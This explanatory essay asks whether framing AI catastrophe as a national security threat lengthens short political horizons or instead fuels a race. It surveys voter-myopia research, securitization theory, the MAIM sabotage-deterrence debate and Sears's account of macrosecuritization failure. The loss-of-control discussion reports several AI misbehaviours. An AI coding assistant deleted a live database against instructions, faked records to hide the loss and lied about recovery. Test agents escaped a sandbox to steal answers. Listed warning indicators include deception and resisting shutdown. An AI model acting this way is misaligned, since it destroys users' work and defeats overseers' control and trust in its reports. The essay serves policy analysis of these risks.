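# Treating AI catastrophe as a security threat: does it overcome short political horizons?

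## Short political horizons and what it means to call something a security threat

An AI catastrophe is a disaster affecting a whole nation or all of humanity that artificial intelligence causes or makes possible. For example, someone might use an AI system to design a biological weapon, or people might lose control of AI systems and be unable to regain it. No such catastrophe has happened yet, and elected governments have a poor record of preparing for disasters that are unlikely in any one term of office. Nuclear war is the major exception. Several states have paid for decades to deter it and to keep a government working if deterrence fails. Some people therefore propose presenting AI catastrophe as a security threat, in the hope that states will take it as seriously as nuclear war. Critics reply that security language leads states to race, speeding up AI development to stay ahead of a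 rival at the expense of safety.

AI is already being called a security threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied twenty-five statements by US government bodies, technical organisations and news media. They report that the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency have taken a part in overseeing AI, while technical organisations more often write of a danger to all of humanity. How much the security label can achieve depends partly on why governments neglect rare disasters.

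### Why elected leaders neglect rare disasters

A leader's political horizon is the period over which they expect reward or blame for results. For an elected leader, that is seldom much longer than a term or two. If a disaster has a 0.5 percent chance of striking in any given year, the chance of getting through four years without it is 0.995⁴, or about 0.980, so a leader with a four-year term faces a risk of about 2 percent. Over fifty years, the chance of escaping it falls to 0.995⁵⁰, or about 0.778, so the country faces a risk of about 22 percent.

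Now suppose that a programme of preparation would halve the yearly chance. Over fifty years the risk drops from about 22 percent to about 12. Within the leader's own term it drops from 2 percent to 1. In roughly ninety-nine terms out of a hundred, then, the programme makes no difference to what happens while its sponsor is in office, and in the remaining one nobody sees the disaster that it averted. The bill arrives at once. A dozen leaders in a row can each bet on a quiet term, each with excellent odds, and between them leave the country with a worse than one-in-five chance of ruin. (The figures are only an illustration. Experts dispute the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, and there is little reason to expect it to stay constant while the technology changes so fast.)

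That calculation assumes that leaders would get credit for preparation that voters could see. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this assumption in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They matched the vote for the president's party in about 3,100 counties with disaster damage and federal disaster spending over the three years before each election. They separated relief, which mostly compensates people for harm already done, from preparedness, such as flood control works and contingency planning. Their model compares each county with itself over time and adjusts for the national swing in each election, so lasting differences between counties cannot explain the result.

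Relief spending won votes. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points there for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even though each dollar prevented an estimated $7 or more of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total, after discounting future savings and allowing for depreciation. These are averages, and since governments probably fund the most pressing projects first, an additional dollar would prevent somewhat less damage. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

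The length of the electoral term explains less of this neglect than one would expect. Healy and Malhotra found little difference between the effects of relief in election year and relief in earlier years, though election-year relief should have counted for more if voters simply forgot what came before. Voters also did not reward projects begun and finished within one presidency, as they should have if the trouble were that projects outlast the leaders who start them. Part of the explanation is that voters responded to relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, and almost no preparedness spending takes that form. A longer term of office would therefore not end the neglect by itself.

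Another explanation is that people treat a small probability as if it were zero. They do not always do so, and a vivid event can make them give a risk a great deal of attention instead. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government invested heavily in preventing further attacks on passenger jets, perhaps too heavily in Healy and Malhotra's view. They attribute this exception to the fact that voters can see airport security and care about it. It is also unclear how far such habits carry over from private life to politics. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) cites earlier research in which people discounted uncertain future harm much less when judging environmental policy than when judging their own finances.

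Gilens and his co-authors go further and dispute that voters are indifferent to preparation. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent said the government should put disaster prevention first, and 20 percent said relief. The researchers also described imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on one or the other. Respondents rewarded the increase in prevention about three times as strongly as the increase in relief. Judging imaginary governors is a weak test of how people vote, and the sample was not random, but results from real referendums point the same way. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82 percent of the state referendums on disaster prevention that the researchers could find, against 75 percent of comparable referendums on all subjects. However, there were only eleven prevention referendums,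 and some followed a recent disaster.

Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. Survey respondents read that a governor had paid for prevention, but a voter who lives behind a strengthened levee may not know about the spending. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, and cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. Officials who believe that have little reason to advertise what they prevent. A small finding in the older study is consistent with this. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency ran Project Impact, a deliberately public scheme that gave communities grants to prepare for disasters. The vote for the Democrats, then the incumbent party, held up 1.9 points better in those places, although Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences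 between the counties could be the cause. Short, speaking to Georgia Tech for *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), thought a backlash unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support in both parties and comes with an explanation of the suffering it will avoid.

What a security label would have to achieve for AI depends on which account is correct. If voters do not want preparation, the label has to change what they want. If they want it but rarely notice it, the label only has to make the preparation visible or let officials prepare without relying on voters to reward them, which is easier. Neither study can settle how voters would treat a catastrophe without precedent, unlike floods, storms and epidemics, which people have at least seen on the news.

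Healy and Malhotra's figures include one episode involving a security threat. Excluding a programme of grants to fire departments, federal preparedness spending fell from $1.59 a head in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Including those grants, which were mostly related to terrorism, it rose from $1.75 to $3.55. Healy and Malhotra interpret this as a shift of priorities from natural disasters to terrorism. Money moved quickly, and some of it seems to have been taken from preparation for floods and earthquakes. But thousands of people had just died in an attack, and the figures cannot separate the effect of calling terrorism a security threat from the effect of the attack itself.

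### The elements of securitization

The standard account of the effect of calling something a security threat comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In the 1990s, many researchers wanted to extend the idea of security beyond armies and borders to poverty, human rights and the environment. The Copenhagen scholars instead asked how any issue becomes a security issue. The best-known version of their answer is in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde.

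They used the term securitization for the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. An ordinary political issue goes through debate, budgets and the usual procedures. Securitization "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game" (from the book, quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept*, 2025).

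In an imaginary case, a president tells the legislature that AI systems beyond human control could destroy the country, and asks for the power to shut down data centres without a court order. The president is the securitizing actor, usually someone whose office makes others listen. The country is the referent object, the thing the actor says is threatened and needs protection. Loss of control is the claimed existential threat, meaning a threat to the referent object's survival and not merely its comfort or prosperity. The legislature is the audience whose agreement the president needs. The power to act without a court order is the extraordinary measure.

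Policy depends on the referent object, meaning whatever is to be protected. When that is the nation, usually facing a named rival, the process is called national securitization. When it is humanity, scholars call the process macrosecuritization, and competition between states can easily undermine it. A president who wanted to protect humanity would have to worry about data centres abroad as well as at home, and could hardly shut down the foreign ones by decree.

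So far the president has only made a securitizing move, an attempt to present the issue as an existential threat. It becomes a securitization if the audience accepts it. If the legislature ignores it or refers it to a committee, AI remains an ordinary political issue. Counting speeches about the end of humanity therefore measures how often people attempt securitization, whether or not they succeed.

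Acceptance is much harder to observe than speech, and the theory is weak on this point. The 1998 book requires only that the argument resonate enough for a government to be able to justify emergency measures, even if it takes none. Later scholars found this too vague to apply. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the field by Thierry Balzacq and co-authors, reports a proposal to treat a change in policy as the sign of success, but policies change by degrees and it is unclear how much change is enough. An argument also seldom has a single audience. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win over public opinion but still obtained the vote of Parliament. Paul Roe, whose analysis the survey cites, distinguishes the moral support that Blair lacked from the formal support that he secured. Formal support may be enough for a government to begin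 acting on AI, but it is less clear whether it is enough to sustain that action for decades.

An issue can come to be treated as a security threat whether or not the danger is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write of AI that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal of danger was persuasive. A majority of Americans came to accept that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction, which he did not. Road accidents kill more people each year than terrorists do, yet no government has declared an emergency over them. Showing that politicians have "constructed" the AI threat therefore does not show that AI is safe, and securitization theory cannot show that the threat is real either. Telling a sound alarm from a false one requires evidence about the AI systems themselves.

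### Wæver's warning

Wæver was wary of the label from the start. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) he treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something beyond describing, like making a promise or naming a ship. An official who says the word claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. Wæver wrote little about the audience in this early version. He wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", and that those in power can always try to use the declaration to gain control of an issue.

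Wæver's main example was Eastern Europe during the Cold War. Communist governments treated contact with the West, and pressure for change at home, as threats to the survival of the state, which gave them a pretext for repression. Western governments that pursued détente tried to give the regimes fewer excuses to treat them that way. Wæver credits this with helping to soften those societies before 1989, and he drew the slogan "less security, more politics!" from it.

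He then asked whether environmental damage should count as a security issue, and some of his doubts apply to AI better than others. Security thinking developed to deal with deliberate enemies, while pollution is mostly unintended. Treating a problem as a security issue tends to put centralised state bodies in charge of it, and they may be poorly suited to the job. It also encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them", so they look for the source of danger abroad and overlook their own contribution. Finally, it favours defending existing arrangements, whether or not they deserve it.

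The third of these worries, about "us" and "them", matters most for AI. A government that has learned to look abroad for enemies, such as rival states, may miss an accident in a domestic laboratory. The first worry is harder to apply. A company that lost control of a system would not have meant to, which makes the event resemble pollution, but a system that resisted attempts to shut it down would look more like an opponent than pollution does. Centralised state bodies may suit AI better than they suit the environment if only a few firms can build the most dangerous systems.

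Wæver accepted that the security label has what Buzan called "enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization", which is what its advocates want. He objected that choosing the label also means choosing a way of handling the problem. For the environment, he thought it would be better to build the costs of damage into ordinary economic decisions.

The opposite process is desecuritization, which moves an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called this the preferred "long-range option", as Hansen (2011) recounts in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*. She identifies several ways this happens. The parties may resolve the underlying danger and return the issue to open debate. They may stabilise a conflict enough to stop speaking of it as a security matter, although it still looms. A new threat may replace the old one. Or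 the issue may drop out of discussion, to the detriment of people who are still in danger. Hansen cites Megan MacKenzie's case of Sierra Leone, where female ex-combatants ceased to count as a security concern after the civil war and missed out on the funding and attention that the men received.

That last case is a problem for the view that desecuritization is always an improvement, because desecuritization returns an issue to ordinary politics, where voters overlook preventive measures such as levees. For this reason, some critics of the Copenhagen School argue that climate change is dire enough to deserve the security label. A milder option, risk-based securitization, treats an issue as a lasting risk to manage through precaution, without naming an enemy or invoking emergency powers.

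### How to tell whether a threat has weight

The weight of a threat is the priority a state gives it. The signs of that priority are attention, money, legal authority and duration, which can be compared across cases as different as missiles and software.

Attention, the time that leaders, legislatures and the public give to a threat, is the easiest to win and the quickest to fade. According to surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite, 30 percent of New Orleans residents in late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded the city, named repair of the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called flood protection the top concern. The two questions differed somewhat, but not enough to explain the drop.

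Money means what the state actually spends, and measuring it should include what lost funding in exchange, as the shift of funds towards counterterrorism after 2001 illustrates. Legal authority means the power to compel, for example by inspecting a laboratory, forbidding an export or stopping a project. A legal power that no official dares to use counts for less than one that officials use regularly.

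Duration is the sign that bears most directly on the political horizon, because it shows whether the effort survives a change of government and the fading of whatever event set it off. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. The expanded work had attention, money and authority at the outset, but its completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and it was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

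Weight is a measure of priority and not of wisdom. A state can spend lavishly for decades on a threat and make it worse.

It is unclear why the security label should help sustain action over time. Securitization creates urgency by claiming that an issue must come before all others, because no other question will matter if the state does not survive. That is an argument for acting today, and people tire of emergencies. Still, the label might lengthen a leader's horizon in at least two ways. It can bring blame forward, so that a president who looks weak on defence loses votes at the next election even if no attack ever comes. It can also pass the work to permanent bodies, such as armed forces and intelligence agencies, whose officials do not stand for election and whose budgets are seldom set from scratch. Either would change a leader's calculation in the 2 percent term without requiring voters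 to think fifty years ahead.

Both seem to work more readily against an identifiable enemy. Voters know what it means to fall behind a rival, and defence ministries know how to plan against one. It is much less clear what it would mean to look weak on loss of control, or which agency would be responsible for it. Whether the security label can lengthen the political horizon may therefore depend on the threat. A government could show all four signs of giving great weight to the danger of a rival's AI, yet give almost none to the danger that its own country's AI might escape control.

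## The case for treating AI catastrophe as a national security threat

The main argument for treating AI catastrophe as a national security threat is that permanent security bodies already have the staff, money and legal powers to prepare for dangers that most voters seldom think about. For AI, all three would have to cover domestic companies as well as foreign enemies.

### Agencies that outlast elections

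An intelligence analyst who starts following a foreign missile programme at thirty may still be following it at fifty-five, four or five presidents later. If AI catastrophe became part of an agency's mission, career officials would likewise work on it even while the president was thinking about something else.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, make a similar argument against critics who doubt that governments have the foresight to respond to advanced AI. They write that intelligence agencies need little prompting to spy on a rival's AI projects, and military cyber units need little prompting to prepare attacks on its data centres, because both do such work even when the stakes are low. They are probably right, but both examples concern foreign AI. The same persistence would help against loss of control only if some agency had a lasting duty to monitor AI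 developers in its own country, and staff who understood what they were seeing.

The United States has a few candidate agencies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that two parts of the Department of Homeland Security have become more involved: the office for countering weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity agency. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) point to a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The bill lists loss of control among the incidents that the Department of Energy, which already looks after the country's nuclear weapons, might have to evaluate. They take it as a sign that policymakers now regard loss of control as a national security concern, but a bill from two senators is weak evidence of that.

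The choice of agency matters because agencies tend to see the danger they exist to fight. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded passages in official documents by theme. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 10.67 percent of coded passages were about militarisation and 3.34 percent were about regulation. The report also mentioned China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60 percent were about militarisation and 20.32 percent were about regulation. The two documents come from different administrations, so comparing them cannot isolate the institution's influence, but it suggests that a defence body given responsibility for AI catastrophe might spend most of its time on China.

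### Planning for a disaster that has never happened

Defence planners routinely prepare for attacks that have never happened. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, want governments to approach loss of control over AI the same way. They argue that even a 5 percent probability of the worst case should make it a security priority, but they don't say over what period. If the risk were spread evenly over twenty years, it would be about 1 percent in a four-year term, half the risk that gave the leader in the earlier example so little reason to act. The figure is unlikely to persuade a politician to act unless someone in government has the job of worrying about small probabilities.

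Their proposal borrows a method called indications and warning, which US intelligence developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. An indicator is something analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. If the indicator is fuel trucks gathering at a missile base, a satellite photograph of the trucks is an indication. Choosing indicators beforehand lets officials agree on a response while they still have time to think.

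For AI, the researchers propose seven indicators, including deceiving people, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources without permission and secretly pursuing goals the operators did not intend. The indications are documented cases of such behaviour, from laboratories or ordinary use. In one 2025 case, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.

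The military definition of an indicator refers to an adversary's intentions or capabilities. The AI version refers to behaviour, so analysts can apply it without naming an enemy or deciding whether a machine has intentions.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use a scale of warning levels to summarise the evidence. At level 0 nobody has observed any of the behaviours, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. At level 4 incidents are widespread and have done measurable harm. At level 5 the means of control have failed and corrective measures do not work. The researchers decline to say which level applies today, but by their descriptions the deleted database alone would rule out levels 0 and 1.

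This method would let a government respond to small failures instead of waiting for a catastrophe. But collecting the evidence is harder than photographing a missile base, because private companies hold most records of AI misbehaviour. Each level also has to trigger some action, but the scale does not yet assign any, and its designers leave specific countermeasures to later publications. They also acknowledge that the warning could come too late. Systems may already be in wide use by level 4, they may act faster than people can respond, and control may fail in a way that nobody listed.

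Officials and the public may also ignore a warning that arrives in time. Leah Siskind, a former Homeland Security official now at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, gives an example in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026). During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and broke into a real company to steal the answers. Siskind complains that "barely anyone treated it as a scandal". People had relaxed the safety limits, designed the test environment and supplied the tool that reached the internet. She argues that such decisions are open to review, and she calls for stronger federal oversight. Siskind studies adversaries' use of AI against the United States, but here she blames an American company. Contrary to what Wæver feared, security thinking does not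 always lead people to look abroad for the source of danger.

Security staff can plan for an unprecedented disaster, but it may take an actual event to get a president's attention. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) urges the United States to plan for a geopolitical crisis driven by technology, but it also observes that national security leaders rarely get to choose what they care about. The attacks of 11 September reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce commitments abroad, and the invasion of Ukraine upended the Biden administration's hopes for stable relations with Moscow.

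### Support from both parties

A programme that both parties want is more likely to survive a change of government, as US spending on nuclear weapons has. AI policy already has some support from both parties. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), countering China's efforts to dominate AI is a rare point of agreement between Republican and Democratic policymakers.

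That agreement on China would have to extend to controlling American AI. A legislator who votes for money to outpace China may still object to inspecting or slowing down American developers. Some spending helps both to compete with China and to prevent catastrophe. For example, protecting an advanced model from theft keeps it from both Chinese spies and terrorists. But buying more computing power for the armed forces does nothing to prevent loss of control over AI, and could make it more likely if the forces come to depend on systems that nobody fully understands.

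A published warning level might help voters judge a president's record on loss of control, which is harder to see than a lead over China. A president would find it awkward to explain having done nothing after the level rose from 2 to 3. But an official who expects that embarrassment also has a reason to keep the level low or secret.

### Powers that civilian regulators lack

Security bodies have legal powers that most civilian regulators do not. Classification lets a company share details of a dangerous capability with officials without publishing them. Export controls let a government forbid the sale of chips or AI models to foreign buyers. National defence laws can compel firms to hand over information. Using these existing powers is also quicker than persuading a legislature to create new ones.

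The security label adds something only where ordinary law would not be enough. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think many proposals for AI do not need it. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and drug companies and aircraft makers already accept similar duties without anyone declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells believe that AI would probably have to be treated as a security threat before a government or an international agency could register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain level of capability.

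The history of Biden's order complicates this distinction. Its reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence. Biden could therefore use security powers to require reports when Congress had passed no law requiring them. But the next president could also drop the rule without Congress, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

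Each of these powers has limits against a domestic accident. Export controls stop a dangerous system from going abroad but do not make it safer at home. Classification may persuade companies to be frank with officials, but it hides the danger, and any work to reduce it, from voters and outside researchers. If people support prevention but seldom notice it, as the surveys by Gilens and colleagues suggest, publicizing that work would be one of the simpler ways to win their support, and secrecy prevents it.

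### *Superintelligence Strategy* and the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, that states should enforce restraint on one another. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They also want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, but most of the debate concerns their plan for deterrence between great powers.

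The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had it, that state might invent new weapons fast enough to overpower every rival, perhaps even one with nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use this power peacefully, so they would see the project to build it as a threat to their survival.

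According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. Even allies would have reason to fear a recursion, because people would oversee very little of the work and could plausibly lose control of the AI systems.

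Rivals could sabotage a recursion, because AI projects are easy to damage. The most advanced ones need enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Rivals would therefore threaten sabotage, from covert interference to open cyberattacks and missile strikes if necessary. Each state would expect this and hold back from a recursion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states refrain from attacking because the victim could destroy them in return.

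If MAIM worked, it would deal with short political horizons by bringing the penalty for recklessness into the president's own term, without any change in what voters want. A president who regards loss of control as a problem for a successor in twenty years would still have to reckon with a rival that might sabotage a data centre next month.

Critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI development with a nuclear launch, which is sudden and usually visible. AI improves in small steps, none of which looks like an obvious reason for war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long concerned with loss of control, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a recursion is about the latest point at which anyone could draw the line. Some researchers think it could move too fast for a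 rival to identify it and respond. Abecassis also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to notice and disrupt it. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has taken down its power grid. The comparison is imperfect, because a gradual speedup in research inside a company is harder to notice than a national blackout. However, companies sometimes announce progress that a spy would struggle to discover. Siskind reports that in early June 2026 Anthropic warned that its models were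 close to improving themselves without human involvement, and called for a temporary global pause.

It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Abecassis notes that developers can restart training from a saved copy. He cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme anyway, so it may as well continue and risk being sabotaged.

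In response, Hendrycks and Khoja lower the standard for success. They argue that threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push a determined state towards safer ones and force it to spend money on defences instead of research. MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can reach a verifiable agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats deterrence as temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving, but accepts that it could provide more time to solve technical safety problems. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a delaying tactic, but it makes MAIM a much weaker guarantee than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests.

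The risk of war is harder to answer. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, which would make their threat of sabotage hard to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates the danger with or without their proposal, and that the proposal would at least give states agreed steps and channels of communication. They are right that rivals may consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, but a government that adopts sabotage as policy will prepare for it, and those preparations may alarm the other side.

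Deterrence works only if both governments already think that superintelligence is near and would be decisive, so MAIM can sustain existing concern but does little to create it. Wildeford and Delaney see reasons for doubt. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind, it could probably steal American models, and its nuclear forces might survive whatever a superintelligence devised. A government that shares those doubts has little reason to risk a war over a data centre.

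Some security specialists would keep the sense of danger but rely less on sabotage. Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That would be easier to monitor, but it would delay many of the benefits of AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of the research organisation RAND, proposes making the United States resilient enough that it need not fear a rival developing AGI first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and assurance along with resilience. These approaches are less likely to start a war, but they bring back the political problem with levees, because a leader who pays for resilience may have nothing to show for it by the next election.

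### When protecting one country protects others

A government that acts only for its own citizens may still make everyone safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this positive linkage, adapting an idea from Buzan and Wæver. Suppose a state fears that terrorists will use AI to design a biological weapon. It requires its AI companies to limit what their models can do in biology, and tells firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. If these measures prevent an epidemic, they also protect neighbouring countries where it could have spread.

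The same reasoning applies to loss of control, because an AI system that escaped from an American company could do damage anywhere. States might also share a motive for prevention, since all of them want to keep their monopoly on the use of force. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that it is easier to use one state's existing institutions than to negotiate with dozens of governments, so national action may be a realistic first step towards macrosecuritization. States would then need to cooperate only on what they could not handle alone.

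Even a hostile motive can make everyone safer. If Washington makes AI companies guard their model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves) from China, it also keeps them from criminals and terrorists. But a state that mainly wants to win may put AI to military use and take fewer precautions, which leaves everyone in more danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the result depends more on how a state describes the threat and responds to it than on whether it sets out to protect the nation or humanity.

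Positive linkage therefore requires measures that reduce the danger itself. Safeguards against AI-made bioweapons meet that condition reasonably well, although a terrorist could turn to a model from a country that lacks them. Safeguards against loss of control meet it less well, because careful American companies cannot protect Americans from a reckless laboratory elsewhere. A government that fears such a laboratory may also try to outpace it.

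Positive linkage also conflicts with MAIM. Guarding model weights is one of the clearest cases of a selfish measure that helps others, but MAIM depends on rival projects remaining open to espionage and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against defences so strong that a rival would see them as a drastic escalation, and one defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counted the theft of weights as a way of narrowing a dangerous lead. A government that followed both arguments would need security that could stop a terrorist group but that Chinese intelligence could still get past.

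Positive linkage relies on the national interest coinciding with everyone else's. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) accepts that leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible, whether or not those interests coincide. On that view, a president could favour Americans in dividing the benefits of AI, but could not risk everyone's survival to secure an American lead.

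## The case that national security framing leads to racing

Critics of national securitization doubt that a government would respect Cibralic's limit after telling its citizens that the country's survival depends on AI. They expect the government to race because it would see falling behind as more dangerous than an accident.

### Sears's theory of macrosecuritization failure

Many of these critics rely on Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a security policy centred on the survival of humanity and warned that a national security approach could make threats to humanity worse. His doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), tries to explain why states so seldom take extraordinary action against such threats. He died in March 2023, soon after finishing it, and a memorial page, *Nathan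 A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces his summary of the argument.

Sears defines macrosecuritization failure as a case in which a credible person or group describes an existential threat to humanity and proposes a way to survive it, but states do too little to remove the danger. He attributes such failures to the lack of a world authority that could declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and act on it, which leaves the decision to the great powers. In another paper, he defined a great power as a state that could destroy humanity with its own capabilities, and found that only the United States, Russia and China qualified.

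Within these states, there are two competing accounts of the danger. In the humanity narrative, the technology itself threatens everyone, and states have to restrain themselves together. In the national narrative, another state threatens the nation, which has to stay stronger than its rival. The great powers may be able to agree on joint action if the humanity narrative prevails, but if the national one does, each puts its own power first and the attempt to protect humanity fails. Persuading one government is not enough, because if Washington accepted the humanity narrative and Beijing did not, American leaders would have good reason to fear that restraint would hand China the lead.

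Sears names three conditions that influence which narrative prevails, including the stability of the distribution of power. A state that expects to keep its position can accept mutual restraint more easily than one that fears a rival is about to overtake it. AI makes this stability hard to achieve because many people in the United States and China believe it could decide which of the two becomes more powerful.

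Another condition is the power and interests of the people trying to persuade the government. A defence ministry may gain money and authority from a race, and it usually has better access to a president than worried scientists do. The last condition is what leaders themselves believe. A president who thinks loss of control is likely has a reason to negotiate even with a distrusted government, while one who thinks it is science fiction will see only the rival as a threat. When the conditions favour the national narrative, Sears writes, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

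Sears drew his evidence from historical cases. He studied three at length (the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014) and several others more briefly. Belfield (2023) reports in *Nathan Sears* that Sears concluded the great powers had agreed to treat as existential threats nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause), but not climate change, biodiversity loss or AI. Researchers had warned that AI might one day threaten humanity, but in Sears's reading the great powers treated it mainly as a means to national supremacy.

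Belfield, who works on existential risk at Cambridge, admired Sears but disagrees with some of these verdicts. He doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. He also thinks the superpowers' agreement to limit missile defences should count as one. With so few cases, one or two changes could noticeably alter the pattern.

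Sears also reached a verdict on AI early, finishing before May 2023, when many leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Until then, few heads of government had heard the humanity narrative from anyone they were likely to listen to, so their inaction may have been due as much to ignorance as to rivalry.

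It is also hard to tell whether the national narrative causes a race or merely accompanies one. If China's rise already drives the United States to compete, officials who talk about national security may be describing a policy they would follow anyway, and different words would change little. Sears's other two conditions leave more room for persuasion, because leaders can change their minds and new groups can gain influence. His theory's case for avoiding the national label is therefore strongest where leaders have not yet decided what they fear.

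Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, rely less on rivalry to explain these failures. They consider the existing explanations ad hoc and look instead at how people think about time. Calling a threat to humanity existential also means claiming that humanity's time could run out, which is difficult for a politician to plan around.

Short horizons also matter in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a scholar's summary of research that builds on Sears. When atomic bombs were new, leaders disagreed about whether they threatened humanity. By the time most people recognised the danger, states had organised their defences around the bomb, and giving it up had become difficult. The scholar thinks AI might follow the same course, and borrows a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk. They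 imagine AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung multiplies a company's money by five, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows how many rungs there are. Companies that care mainly about the next few years will always be tempted to take another step. That temptation doesn't depend on a foreign rival, so keeping AI away from the defence ministry would not make them stop.

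### How more concern can lead to less caution

Suppose officials in a technology ministry are worried about loss of control and want companies to test each new model for six months before using it. To get attention, they present the danger as a threat to national security. The proposal goes to a defence committee, whose members are responsible for protecting the nation, so they ask who might use AI against it. A rival state is a much easier answer than software, because it has a government, a history of hostility and plans that spies can report on. Once the committee sees the rival's progress as the main threat, six months of testing seems to help the rival. The referent object, meaning what is to be protected, has changed from humanity to the nation. The committee now treats the rival rather than the technology as the threat, and favours speed over restraint.

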